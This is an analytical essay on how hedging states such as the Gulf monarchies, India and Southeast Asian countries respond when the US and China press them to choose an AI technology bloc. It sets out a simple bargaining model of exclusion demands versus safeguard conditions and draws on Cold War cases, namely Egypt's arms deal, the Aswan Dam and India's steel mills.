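# How hedging states respond when pressed to choose an AI technology bloc

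## Hedging, technology blocs and the kinds of conditions

A hedging state is a country that keeps useful ties with rival great powers to avoid depending on any one of them. The United States and China both want to supply such countries with the chips, data centres and software for artificial intelligence (AI), along with the rules for using them. The Gulf monarchies, India and most of Southeast Asia would like to keep dealing with both.

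In 2026 American policy treated these countries differently. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government and certain companies licence-free access to AI chips (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). In November it put Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand under new licence rules for the same kind of goods (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

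The first decision may have been partly a reward for choosing a side, and the second partly a penalty for not choosing. Judging that requires knowing what Washington wanted from each government, what each could have got elsewhere, and what each then did. The more general question is whether demanding an exclusive choice makes hedging states more or less likely to accept rules on safety and security, and to keep them.

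### What counts as hedging

The term "hedging" comes from finance, where an investor hedges by taking a second position that pays out if the first loses. Scholars of international relations borrowed it to describe Southeast Asian governments that were deepening their ties with a rising China while helping to keep the American navy nearby. In one of the most widely used definitions, Evelyn Goh wrote in 2005 that states hedge when they cannot settle on a more straightforward strategy and instead cultivate a middle position, so as not to choose one side "at the obvious expense of another". Singapore, for example, opened a naval base in 2001 that can berth American aircraft carriers, and has held regular defence talks with China since 2008, as Goh recounts in The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers*.

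Cheng-Chwee Kuik, in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, treats hedging as insurance that a government seeks when the stakes are high and the future is unclear. In his account, a hedger does three things at once. It keeps signalling that it takes no side, which lowers the risk that a patron will drag it into a war or abandon it in one. It spreads its economic and strategic ties so that no single partner can coerce it. And it defers to a great power on some matters while defying it on others, so that it has options if things go wrong. A hedger works to maintain a fallback, which is what it can get if it refuses an offer.

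Kuik contrasts hedging with two older strategies, balancing and bandwagoning. A balancing state sides fully with one power against another it fears, mostly through alliances and arms. A bandwagoning state sides with the rising or threatening power itself, for profit or safety. In Kuik's reading, Australia balances against China while Malaysia and Vietnam hedge, even though both have territorial disputes with China in the South China Sea and Australia has none.

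Non-alignment is closer to hedging. In the 1950s and 1960s it meant refusing to join either Cold War bloc. Hedgers now form partnerships with all the blocs, though some still call this non-alignment. Laïdi and Tiberghien (2026), in *The Hedgers*, think the modern practice is fundamentally different because the states have changed. India relied on American food aid in those decades, but it now has the money and the arms to build ties with several great powers at once.

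Their book covers eight states: India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, South Africa and Brazil. They define strategic hedging as repeated and sustained engagement with all the major powers, with no formal alliance and no restriction on what the state may do with others. They add that such a policy "recoils from exclusive measures", such as sanctions or boycotts against a great power. If this is right, a hedger would have to give up its foreign policy to drop all Chinese suppliers, but not to lock the server room.

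Scholars disagree about how well hedging holds up under pressure. Laïdi and Tiberghien cite Kai He and Huiyun Feng, who suspect that US–China competition may already have opened an "after-hedging" era. Laïdi and Tiberghien accept this for American allies such as Japan and Australia, and "somewhat" for Singapore and Thailand, but not for the eight states they study, which they say do not depend on American security guarantees. That description fits India much better than the Gulf states. Their survey of 2025 also shows mixed responses. Vietnam and Indonesia accommodated American demands because they needed the trade, the Gulf states accepted very large financial demands, and India, Brazil and South Africa resisted.

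Other scholars doubt that hedging is a useful concept. In *Hedging as Risk Management*, Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) point out that if any mix of engagement and protection counts as hedging, then nearly every state hedges. Even a state in open military resistance to a neighbour would qualify if the two kept trading. They would reserve the term for managing risks (dangers that might materialise) and use "balancing" for responses to threats (dangers that already have an identifiable source). They also cite David Martin Jones and Nicole Jenne, who see hedging as little more than prudent diplomacy.

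Chang argues in *Not between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* that the usual concept of hedging is unfalsifiable. Scholars have at some point described nearly every country in the Asia-Pacific as hedging, including Japan and Australia, with North Korea about the only exception. Chang proposes judging the military, political and economic sectors separately, and looking in each for a risk that the government itself names, a measure against that risk, and deliberate ambiguity. On this view, military ties with Washington do not offset trade with Beijing, because they address a different risk.

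The critics seem right that "hedging" explains little by itself. Saying that Malaysia buys from both sides because it hedges is nearly circular. But the term is testable as a description if it is applied piece by piece, as Chang advises. A state that has given up one side's suppliers in some field is not hedging in that field, whatever its diplomats say. Official labels don't help, since governments avoid the word. Kuik observes that they do so partly because it sounds two-faced and partly because announcing a hedge would reveal distrust.

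Goh holds that a treaty ally of one great power cannot really hedge between that power and its rival, whereas Kuik counts Thailand, Qatar and the UAE as hedgers despite their American ties. Kuik's looser definition is more useful for AI, since a government can host American troops and still buy Chinese telecoms equipment.

### The AI supply chain, layer by layer

AI depends on layers of goods and services that the industry calls a stack, and each layer has a different set of sellers.

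The specialised chips that train and run AI models are at the bottom. The American company Nvidia leads in designing them, and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. Washington can therefore restrict the best chips almost anywhere, and since October 2022 it has tightened the limits on what Chinese companies may obtain. China's Huawei also sells AI chips. But Chinese firms have been using American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, a loophole that the broadcaster CNA describes in *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). Their use of this loophole suggests that Chinese chips do not meet their needs at home, so China is a real but second-best fallback for chips.

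Data centres, the buildings that house the chips, are a much more open market. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that American and Chinese technology giants have both pledged billions of dollars to the region, seeking land, electricity and customers. The host country is also a supplier here, because it controls the land and the power.

Cloud companies rent out computing power, which customers abroad can use without importing chips, an arrangement known as remote access. American companies dominate the market, and even European Union members rely overwhelmingly on them, though Chinese providers such as Alibaba compete for business in Southeast Asia.

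The layer above the cloud is the models, the trained AI systems themselves. American laboratories have the strongest models and mostly sell access to them online. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, puts open models five to twelve months behind closed ones. That delay is tolerable for many government services, so a state that loses access to American models still has a good fallback.

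The last layer is standards, the technical norms and legal rules for AI, which governments supply. Tran contrasts an American approach led by firms and investors, a Chinese one with state security assessments and compulsory filing of algorithms, and a European one that grades systems by risk and calls for outside audits. Standards are not scarce, so a country can copy a European audit rule and an American testing method in the same law.

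A state can thus hedge in one layer and commit in another. It might buy only American chips, let a Chinese company build a data centre next door, run a Chinese open model on the American chips and write its own rules. The London think tank Chatham House, in a paper on AI strategies for middle powers, treats the UAE as a case of deliberate alignment, a country that gave up full technological independence for privileged access to American AI. It names Singapore and Japan as countries suited to hedging, which in its sense means assembling a system from several foreign suppliers plus some domestic parts. (The Japanese mix it describes is American and Japanese. That protects Tokyo against a single vendor, which is not the same as hedging between Washington and Beijing.)

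A state that aligns with one bloc loses access to the rival's technology and is exposed if its patron changes its policy. A state that hedges has to pay engineers to make different systems work together, and every supplier may come to distrust it.

A government that controls the chips can also attach terms to what happens several layers up. The November 2026 rule does this by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A state that has committed to one bloc's chips may therefore have less room to hedge on cloud services than it supposed.

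### Exclusion demands and safeguard conditions

*The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (Chatham House, 2025) describes the American pitch as a binary choice: "our tech, or theirs?" A forced choice is an offer or threat that lets a state have one side's technology only if it gives up the other's. Suppliers also ask for many other things, which are easily lumped together with forced choices as "strings attached".

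An exclusion demand requires the state to drop a rival's suppliers, investors or organisations. For example, a state might be allowed to import American chips only if its national telecoms company first removes its Huawei equipment. A safeguard condition governs how the state guards, uses, reports on or re-exports the technology it receives, whoever else it deals with. It might require the state to let inspectors count the imported chips once a year. *The US-China AI chip war* (Eco-Business) makes the same distinction for Southeast Asia, where governments face one dilemma over aligning their technology with a great power and another over preventing diversion, the passing of controlled goods to a barred party.

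A condition is roughly a safeguard, rather than an exclusion, if the state could meet it in full and still buy from the rival. Some conditions pass this test formally but come close to failing it in practice. For example, a limit on renting American chips to Chinese companies is a safeguard, because the country can still buy Chinese chips and welcome Chinese investors. But it will feel a lot like exclusion to a data centre operator who built for Chinese customers.

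Safeguards can be security conditions, which aim to prevent theft, spying, diversion or use by a rival, or safety conditions, which aim to prevent harm from the AI system itself. For security, BIS asked in a licensing rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 that the final recipient of the chips screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and that an independent laboratory test every shipment before it left the United States. For safety, a supplier might require a hospital network to test a diagnostic model before use and report serious failures.

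Official language often groups conditions such as customer screening with conditions such as testing and incident reports. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted the world into tiers for access to AI chips, BIS promised access to those who would accept "certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The difference matters because the two kinds of conditions benefit different parties. Customer screening mainly protects the supplier's lead over its rival, and the host country bears much of the cost. Testing and incident reports protect the host's own hospitals and power grids, so the host might want them anyway.

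Tran also argues that, because the great powers cannot reliably verify each other's AI systems, a country in between with trusted auditors could gain influence by certifying systems for both sides. Tran infers this from the structure of the situation, and it would apply to fairly few countries, since few have auditors whom both Washington and Beijing would trust.

### Four questions for each case

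The same questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a Cold War reactor sale and a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

1. What did the supplier demand: exclusion, safeguards or both, and in which layer?
2. What was the state's fallback, including supply from the rival?
3. What did the supplier offer in return, and what did it threaten?
4. What did the state accept?

A state may accept a harsh demand because the offer was generous or because it had no alternative. The offer and the fallback have to be considered together, since states in these two positions can be expected to behave differently once an alternative appears.

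A government can accept a condition to four degrees. It can sign the condition, which is easy. It can carry the condition out, so that, for instance, data centre staff actually turn customers away. Someone other than the government and its companies can check that this happens. Finally, the condition can last through a change of government, a better offer from the rival or the end of the supplier's close attention. Signatures are public and usually reported, while checks are often confidential, so the record will usually make acceptance look firmer than it is. The AI deals of 2024 to 2026 are too recent to say much about whether their conditions will last.

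Whether a condition lasts also depends on the supplier. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A government that had rearranged its data centres to suit the rule would still have been meeting its conditions after Washington dropped them.

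## When a hedging state gains by accepting conditions

A government that receives an offer of AI technology has to compare it with what it would have if it refused. A simple numerical model of this comparison explains how a state could accept strict rules on guarding chips, yet reject the same rules once the supplier also demands that it drop the supplier's rival. The model is only an illustration. Its numbers are arbitrary, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real country.

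### A small bargaining model

Suppose a state can buy from supplier A, which attaches conditions, and from supplier B, which is A's rival. Six quantities matter:

- *a* is the value to the state of A's technology.
- *p* is the chance, as the state sees it, that A will keep supplying.
- *b* is the value of B's technology, the state's fallback.
- *o* is the overlap, the value that either supplier could provide and that the state can enjoy only once.
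- *c* is the cost of A's safeguards, such as guards, audits and lost customers.
- *x* is the harm from dropping B, through B's retaliation and the state's lost autonomy.

A state that refuses A's offer gets *b*. If A asks only for safeguards, a state that accepts has both suppliers and gets *pa + b − o − c*, which is at least as good as refusing if *c ≤ pa − o*. If A also demands exclusivity, a state that accepts gives up *b*, suffers *x* and gets *pa − c − x*, so it accepts only if *c ≤ pa − x − b*. Exclusivity therefore lowers the highest *c* the state would accept by *b + x − o*.

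Let *a* = 10, *o* = 2 and *x* = 1, and vary the other two.

| Chance that A keeps supplying (*p*) | Fallback (*b*) | Most costly safeguards accepted without exclusivity | Most costly safeguards accepted with exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 5 | none |

In the second row, the state accepts safeguards that cost 2 if they are the only condition but refuses them as part of an exclusive deal, so A gets neither the exclusion nor the safeguards if it insists on both. In the last row, the state refuses an exclusive deal even if the safeguards are free. Doubt about A lowers both limits equally, but the limit for an exclusive deal starts lower.

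The overlap cannot be larger than *b*, so the state always loses at least *x* by accepting exclusivity. The loss is close to *x* if A can supply nearly everything B does, and large if B sells things A doesn't, such as cheap network equipment to go with A's chips. A supplier can therefore reduce the loss by widening its range. If A adds products worth 4 that duplicate B's, the exclusive limit in the second row rises from 1 to 4.6, while the other limit falls from 7 to 6.6.

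Economists who study coercion start from a similar comparison. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a hegemon, a dominant country that can threaten to withhold inputs from others. Its power is the gap between what a foreign government or firm gets by complying and what it gets by refusing. The hegemon can widen this gap by improving its offer or by making refusal worse, as an exclusion demand does.

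They also find that a hegemon's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply. Controlling 95 percent of an input gives much more power than controlling 85 percent, because that extra 10 percent is enough for a medium-sized country to hold out. Their estimates concern finance and manufacturing, not AI chips. But if chips work the same way, modest Chinese chip exports would change what Washington could demand.

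Current trade is a poor guide to the size of *b*. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) returns to an older argument that a country's dependence on a trade relation depends on how well it could find a substitute if that relation were cut. Most empirical work after that argument used observed trade flows instead. A state that buys almost nothing from China may still have a good fallback if it could start buying next year.

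### When exclusivity can pay for itself

The rival's presence may itself be the security risk. Suppose B's engineers maintain the network inside a data centre that holds A's chips. Guarding the chips might cost 9 if the engineers stayed and 2 if they left. With a fallback of 4, the state would refuse the arrangement that keeps the engineers, since 9 is above its limit of 7, and accept the exclusive one, since 2 is below 4. This argument covers only the sites where the rival's presence creates the risk, so it doesn't justify removing B's equipment from a phone network in another city.

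A may also offer more technology in return for exclusivity. For exclusivity to be worthwhile, the extra technology must be worth at least *b + x − o* to the state, after allowing for the chance that A stops supplying. This threshold is 3 in the first row and 6 in the second, so *a* would have to rise from 10 to about 13.3 and 16.7, respectively.

*The demand-boost theory of exclusive dealing* (Calzolari, Denicolò and Zanchettin, 2019) analyses the same trade between companies. A seller who wants exclusivity must compensate the buyer for giving up other products. When the dominant seller has a big advantage, it needs to cut its price only slightly, and exclusivity is profitable. When its advantage is small and it faces one strong rival, the two can bid against each other for all of the buyer's business, and the buyer may gain. By analogy, Washington could get exclusivity in advanced chips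 with fairly small concessions, but would have to offer much more for it in open models or telecoms equipment.

Third, exclusivity may make the supplier's legislature trust the deal, which raises *p*. If a deal that tolerates Chinese suppliers has a 60 percent chance of surviving Congress and an exclusive one has a 90 percent chance, the state with a fallback of 4 will accept the same safeguards either way. If its fallback were 7, exclusivity would have to raise the chance by 60 percentage points for that to hold.

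Legislatures sometimes overturn such bargains. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion over nuclear weapons, describes how the Reagan administration tried in the mid-1980s to keep its nuclear demands on South Africa separate from its demands over apartheid, until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions.

Finally, a forced choice may come with a deadline. A hedger that expects better offers next year gains by waiting, so refusing is worth more to it than *b*. A believable deadline removes that gain. However, a supplier can also set a deadline for a deal that requires only safeguards, so this supports deadlines more than exclusivity.

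### The case for a forced choice

The main argument for forcing a choice is that dependence makes conditions enforceable. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) explains that a country controlling a hub, such as a payment system or a chip supply chain, has leverage only while others have no alternative, so it resists their efforts to diversify. *The Great Game* (2026), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, analyses two hegemons competing for influence over everyone else. In one strategy, "containment", a hegemon limits sales to its rival and presses other countries to stop buying from that rival.

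A state has to keep the conditions it signs, so it matters how much it would lose by breaking them. In the model, a state with both suppliers that breaks A's safeguards and loses A's supply is worse off by *pa − o − c*. A state that gave up B is worse off by *pa − c − x*, less whatever it can still get from B. With the first row's numbers and safeguards costing 2, the hedger loses 5 and the exclusive partner loses 6 if B will no longer sell to it at all. If B takes it back on terms worth more than 1, the exclusive partner has less to lose than the hedger. The argument that a hedger has less to lose is much stronger where the two suppliers' products are close substitutes. With an overlap of 4, the hedger's loss falls to 3.

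Competition between suppliers can also weaken safeguards, and nuclear technology is the usual example. According to *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market*, buyers play suppliers off against each other when no cartel regulates transfers, and the great powers are most likely to stem proliferation when a single power dominates the system. *Atoms for ASEAN*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, applies this to Southeast Asia, where the US, China and Russia are competing to sell reactors. Indonesia and Vietnam are seeking enrichment and reprocessing programmes, which can provide a path to weapons. The paper explores multilateral nuclear arrangements as a remedy, rather than bilateral exclusivity. An American ultimatum would leave the Chinese and Russian sellers in place.

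The political scientist Victor Cha examined more than 40 occasions between 2013 and 2020 on which American allies faced a binary choice. According to the East-West Center, he concluded that hedging becomes less viable as competition intensifies, because choosing one side inevitably alienates the other. But he also found that "takers", the less influential states that act on short-term interest, are more likely than "shapers" to cut ties with the United States. Forcing a choice may therefore backfire with the states most exposed to pressure.

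AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that whether a hedging state gains by accepting conditions depends on what AI turns out to be. If AI is mainly a military asset, the great powers will share it with a trusted circle, and other countries must pick a patron and prove that they can guard model weights and police leaks. If it is more like oil, the great powers will want customers, and a country with something to sell can deal with both. Between these cases, a great power trades access for allegiance, which the essay describes as the aim of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Exclusive deals work better when the best closed models are further ahead of open ones and American-controlled chips are scarcer.

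### The case for open competition

Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, think that the United States has considerable leverage but could waste it. They argue that demanding full decoupling from China "is likely to backfire", especially where Washington has no substitute for what the Chinese supply. They note that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones, and that Chinese state banks lend with few explicit conditions. The larger emerging economies are also the most inclined to hedge. They warn that if Washington refuses to coexist with any Chinese technology, it may be left with smaller partners such as Costa Rica or Uruguay.

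They support some exclusion demands. They want Washington to require local companies that receive large numbers of AI chips to strip out Chinese networking equipment and cut financial ties with American adversaries, and to lobby for limits on Huawei in the public sector. They also want aligned export controls and data centre security standards. So the disagreement is mostly about scope. In the model, a state that accepts a narrow exclusion loses only the part of *b* that it gives up, which might be 1 out of 7, and probably faces less retaliation.

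Lu and Winter-Levy also think that the first supplier of cloud infrastructure keeps an advantage, because switching requires new hardware, software and training. This supports both sides of the debate over exclusivity conditions. If early customers tend to stay, Washington doesn't need to forbid them to buy elsewhere. But Chinese infrastructure would be just as hard to replace once installed, which is a reason to keep it out from the start.

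The most developed theoretical argument for restraint comes from Clayton and colleagues' work on coercion and fragmentation. Governments that expect pressure build alternatives in advance, even inefficient ones. In the simplest version of their model, every country abandons the hegemon's financial system for its own, and all would have been better off without the coercion or the defences against it. The hegemon does better if it binds itself to limit its demands, for example through an international organisation, because others then stay in its network. A state that foresees the hegemon's leverage may avoid becoming dependent, which counts against the enforcement argument that dependence gives leverage. The result assumes that countries can foresee the pressure and build an alternative. Few states could build their own advanced chips, so the rest would be more likely to turn to China.

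### What threats and aid conditions have achieved

*When Do Threats Work?* cites estimates that American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method. It attributes many failures to an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder for the target to believe that complying will bring relief. Targets often face several demands under the same penalty and fear that conceding on one will not help. In the 1990s, for example, Saddam Hussein came to think that Iraq would face sanctions whether or not it admitted inspectors.

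One remedy is to separate the demands, so that partial compliance earns partial relief. In negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Obama administration separated the nuclear programme from Iran's missiles and foreign policy. By contrast, when an AI offer bundles safeguards with the exclusion of rival suppliers, a state willing to accept audits gets nothing for them unless it also drops Huawei.

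Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise argue that a coercer needs believable assurances as well as believable threats. The think tank CNAS (2019) says Washington has seriously undermined its assurances through its conduct towards Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. In the model this is a low *p*, and a supplier whose rules change from year to year has the same problem.

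The success rates probably understate the effect of threats, because they leave out cases where a threat deterred a state from acting in the first place. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that American sanctions since the late 1970s failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but did deter states from starting them. If technology purchases follow the same pattern, it should be easier to keep a rival's equipment out of a new data centre than to make a government remove it from an old network.

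Research on aid bears more directly on the fallback. In *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, Hernandez (2017) studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached 15 percent fewer conditions to its loans for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid.

McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* argues that a Chinese alternative matters when it is credible, meaning that the borrower already receives Chinese aid and shares China's foreign policy positions. Such borrowers accept fewer conditions overall, and fewer politically sensitive ones, such as reforms that would expose government spending to scrutiny. McLean also cites Dunning's finding that Western aid promoted democracy better after the Cold War, once the Soviet alternative had gone, than during it. However, Clarke and Dolan, whom McLean also discusses, found that Chinese bilateral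 aid had no effect on how strict the Bank's conditions were.

The World Bank doesn't require borrowers to give up Chinese money, so these studies don't test exclusivity, but they do show that loan conditions weaken when borrowers can also turn to China. In the model, a fallback weakens safeguards in a non-exclusive deal only to the extent that the two offers overlap. Loans overlap almost completely, since a dollar from Beijing can replace a dollar from Washington. Advanced chips have had no such close substitute, which suggests that Chinese competition should erode chip safeguards less than it eroded loan conditions. McLean's distinction also applies to chip safeguards. A rule that reduces a ruler's power will meet more resistance than one that only costs money, so a state could be more reluctant to accept an audit that reveals how its security service uses AI than a requirement to build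 an expensive fence.

### What the model leaves out

The model represents the state as a single decision-maker. In practice, a defence ministry may want the American offer while a telecoms company depends on Chinese equipment. A deal that is a net gain for the country in the model can still fail because the people who would lose from it run the network.

The model also has only one round, but once a state has dismantled its Chinese systems, its fallback is worse and A can make new demands. A government that foresees this will ask for more at the start or keep a little Chinese capacity in reserve.

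An exclusive deal gives the state a reason to cheat beyond the ordinary temptation to skimp on safeguards, so inspectors have more to watch. In the first row, when safeguards reduce its payoff by 2, the state signs because the exclusive deal gives it 6 and refusing gives it 4. But it would have had 9 with the safeguards alone, and it can recover at least 2 of the missing 3 by quietly going back to B. With a fallback of 7, it could recover at least 5.

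Farrell (2005), in *Deconstructing Chicago on Exclusive Dealing*, considers why a buyer would sign an exclusive contract that harms it. Farrell answers that the harmed buyer need not be the one who signs, and that the option the signer rejected may be the wrong baseline for judging harm. Both points apply to states. If enough of a state's neighbours sign exclusive deals, the rival supplier may leave the region, and the state loses its fallback even if it never signed anything. A state's signature also shows only that the deal was better than refusing after the ultimatum. The deal may still be worse than what the state had before.

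Those who favour forcing a choice should expect states that badly want American chips, above all in the Gulf, to cut Chinese ties and keep them cut, and states left free to hedge to let chips and know-how leak. Those who favour open competition should expect governments without an alliance to accept inspections and limits on use, but to refuse demands to exclude China, or comply only in name, wherever China offers a good alternative, as it does in telecoms and open models.

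A state may also drop Chinese suppliers because it fears China, as India might. For such a state, *b* is small and it loses little by accepting exclusivity, so its decision is not evidence of whether an American demand would work on other states.

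## Cold War aid when the rival could replace the supplier

In the Cold War, a government that disliked one superpower's terms for weapons, dams or steel mills could sometimes turn to the other, as Egypt and India did. American officials recorded much of the bargaining as it happened, and the State Department has since published many of their memoranda in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. These cases are better evidence of how a good alternative affects a supplier's conditions than of how states respond to demands for exclusivity, since Washington seldom openly demanded that recipients shut out the Soviet Union.

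### Egypt buys arms from the East

In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Laron (2007) uses Czech and Russian archives to show that Egyptian governments after 1945 preferred Western weapons but could not accept the political conditions attached to them. Britain and the United States would arm Egypt only if it joined an anti-Soviet defence pact, which the Egyptian public firmly opposed. Membership might not have formally barred Egypt from buying Soviet goods, but a member's army could hardly have bought Soviet tanks, so in practice this was a forced choice. Egyptian leaders offered secret commitments instead, but Britain refused them and the United States insisted on a public alliance.

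For years Egypt had no reliable alternative to Western arms. Czechoslovakia secretly agreed in 1951 to supply arms in exchange for cotton, but each year it gave a new reason for not delivering them. Stalin stayed out of the Middle East because he feared British retaliation. Khrushchev was bolder, and in July 1954 the Soviet ambassador told Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had won a power struggle in Cairo that spring, that Moscow was ready in principle to sell arms. Nasser did not follow up until March 1955 because he still expected a deal with Washington.

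In Laron's account, two events early in 1955 led Egypt to seek Soviet arms. Turkey and Iraq formed the alliance that became the Baghdad Pact, which gave the West an Arab partner to use in Egypt's place, and Israel raided Gaza. In April an Egyptian official asked the Soviets for arms. Washington agreed in June to sell Egypt some weapons, but when it sent the price in August, Nasser made an unprecedented request to pay in Egyptian pounds. Laron thinks Nasser was by then negotiating with the Americans only for show. In September Nasser announced the arms deal with Czechoslovakia. The Soviet bloc accepted payment mostly in cotton over twelve years.

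The Egyptian ambassador told John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, that Egypt's arms deal with Czechoslovakia was commercial and had no political provisions, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, October 17, 1955*. Moscow had little need for them. Nasser was already campaigning against the Baghdad Pact, and Laron identifies that campaign as a key reason for Soviet approval. Nasser soon arranged a Czechoslovak arms deal for Syria as well. Switching suppliers can be hard even when a replacement is willing. Egypt got its weapons, but its army had serious difficulty absorbing them, as Laron found in *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*.

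### The Aswan High Dam

The arms deal at first brought Egypt a better Western offer. Nasser wanted a dam at Aswan that would control the Nile's floods, generate power and add a third to Egypt's farmland. Hoover predicted in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Hoover)* that Egypt would probably accept Soviet help if the West refused. Dulles approved Hoover's plan in December 1955. The dam would cost about $1.1 billion, of which $500 million had to be in foreign currency. The World Bank would lend $200 million, and the United States and Britain would give $200 million over ten years, plus a smaller grant for the first stage.

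In return, Egypt had to raise the local currency, agree with Sudan on dividing the Nile's waters, put the contracts out to competitive bidding and take on no foreign debt that would impair its ability to repay the Bank. None of these conditions required Egypt to break with the Soviet Union, though the debt limit came close because Egypt had just bought Soviet-bloc arms on twelve-year terms.

Egypt objected to the terms as an infringement of its sovereignty, according to The Water Diplomat's *From development aid to geopolitical leverage* (2026), which summarises research by Asit Biswas and Cecilia Tortajada. It sent counterproposals, and the talks dragged on into the summer. American officials did not know how good Egypt's alternative was. The ambassador had said in October that the Soviets were offering materials and technicians at 2 percent interest. By July 1956 the officials had one report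 of an interest-free Soviet loan of $400 million, repayable in cotton over sixty years, and another that the Soviet foreign minister had made no firm offer.

On 13 July Dulles told President Eisenhower that the Egyptians would now accept the original terms and withdraw their counterproposals, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*, Assistant Secretary Allen estimated that Nasser wanted to hedge by getting a Western dam while "remaining free to collaborate with the Soviet bloc in other activities". Allen thought that going ahead would be "contrary to our entire policy towards Egypt". He advised Dulles to tell the Egyptians privately that the United States could not proceed for now, and to hold out hope of later aid if Egypt's actions showed that it wished to cooperate. Someone wrote "Not approved" at the end of the memorandum,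 and on 19 July Dulles withdrew the offer.

American officials later gave several reasons for the refusal. One told an Egyptian counterpart that Egypt's economy had worsened since December, and complained of hostile broadcasts and Egypt's recognition of communist China, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Waldorf Astoria, New York, October 9, 1956*. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eisenhower and the Suez Canal Crisis* adds opposition in Congress from supporters of Israel and from cotton states that did not want to subsidise a competitor. The economic reason is disputed. The World Bank's president, Eugene Black, thought Egypt's finances had not changed much and the offer should stand, but Hoover said Black had not seen all the intelligence on what Egypt owed for Soviet arms, according to *Memorandum From the Acting Deputy Legal Adviser (Meeker)*. A press clipping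 in the CIA's files describes the refusal as a deliberate lesson to neutrals who played Moscow off against Washington.

If Washington withdrew its aid offer largely because of Egypt's ties with the Soviet bloc, it had in effect added an exclusion demand after Egypt had accepted the other conditions. Egypt might not have kept to the debt limit for ten years, given what it was spending on arms, but the withdrawal meant this was never tested.

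Five days later the Soviet ambassador told the press that Moscow would finance the dam if Egypt asked, according to Byroade's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*. On 26 July Nasser seized the company that ran the Suez Canal, saying that its revenue could pay for the dam. Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt that autumn but withdrew under American and Soviet pressure. The Soviet Union signed its first loan for the dam in December 1958, more than two years after its ambassador's statement, and supplied the engineers and machinery.

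### Did the refusal cause Egypt's turn?

The American refusal may have driven Egypt further towards an alliance with the Soviet Union, as is commonly said, for example in HISTORY.com's *United States withdraws offer of aid for Aswan Dam* (2009), but Egypt was already moving that way. The arms deal came ten months before the refusal, and Laron traces Egypt's attempts to buy arms from the communist bloc back to 1946. Those attempts failed until Khrushchev changed Soviet policy, a change that had little to do with anything Dulles did.

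The canal seizure also had several motives. Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)* lists revenge for the refused aid, a wish to show independence from the old colonial powers, and a desire for the canal company's profits. Biswas and Tortajada see the seizure as part of a longer conflict between lenders who set conditions and a new state that regarded building large infrastructure as its sovereign right.

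The refusal probably lost the West the dam but not Egypt as a whole, and Moscow did not gain an exclusive client. Egypt took large shipments of subsidised American wheat from the end of the 1950s until the mid-1960s, while Soviet engineers were working at Aswan.

### Steel mills for India

India used several foreign suppliers to build its steel industry. By the early 1960s it had three government mills, each with an initial capacity of about a million tons a year. The Soviet Union had built Bhilai, West Germany had built Rourkela and Britain had built Durgapur. According to the CIA's *Transmittal of Material* (1963), each country was also going to finance and equip the expansion of the mill it had built. Although each mill depended on one supplier, India did not depend on any one supplier for all its steel.

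The Soviet Union committed $249 million to Bhilai, to be repaid over twelve years at 2.5 percent interest. India could pay in rupees or exports, which spared its scarce hard currency. The Soviet Union did not ask India to stop buying from the West, and such a demand would probably have failed because two Western mills were already under construction. Bhilai gave the Soviet Union a showpiece. The CIA judged it an outstanding success that had exceeded its rated capacity, but Time's *Foreign Aid*, written the same year, reported that costs had run far over estimates at all three mills and that Bhilai produced at higher cost than India's private plants. Rourkela had so many breakdowns and labour disputes that it became known as "the sick child" of Indian industry.

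India wanted the United States to build the fourth mill, at Bokaro, with a final capacity of four million tonnes. Washington was considering a first loan of $512 million and another $379 million later, which would have made Bokaro the largest American aid project anywhere. In May 1963 India's steel minister told the upper house of parliament that the two sides still had to settle raw materials, capital costs and a suggestion that Americans direct construction and early operation (Rajya Sabha, *Steel Project at Bokaro*, 1963). The minister thought they could settle all of these but insisted that the state would own the mill.

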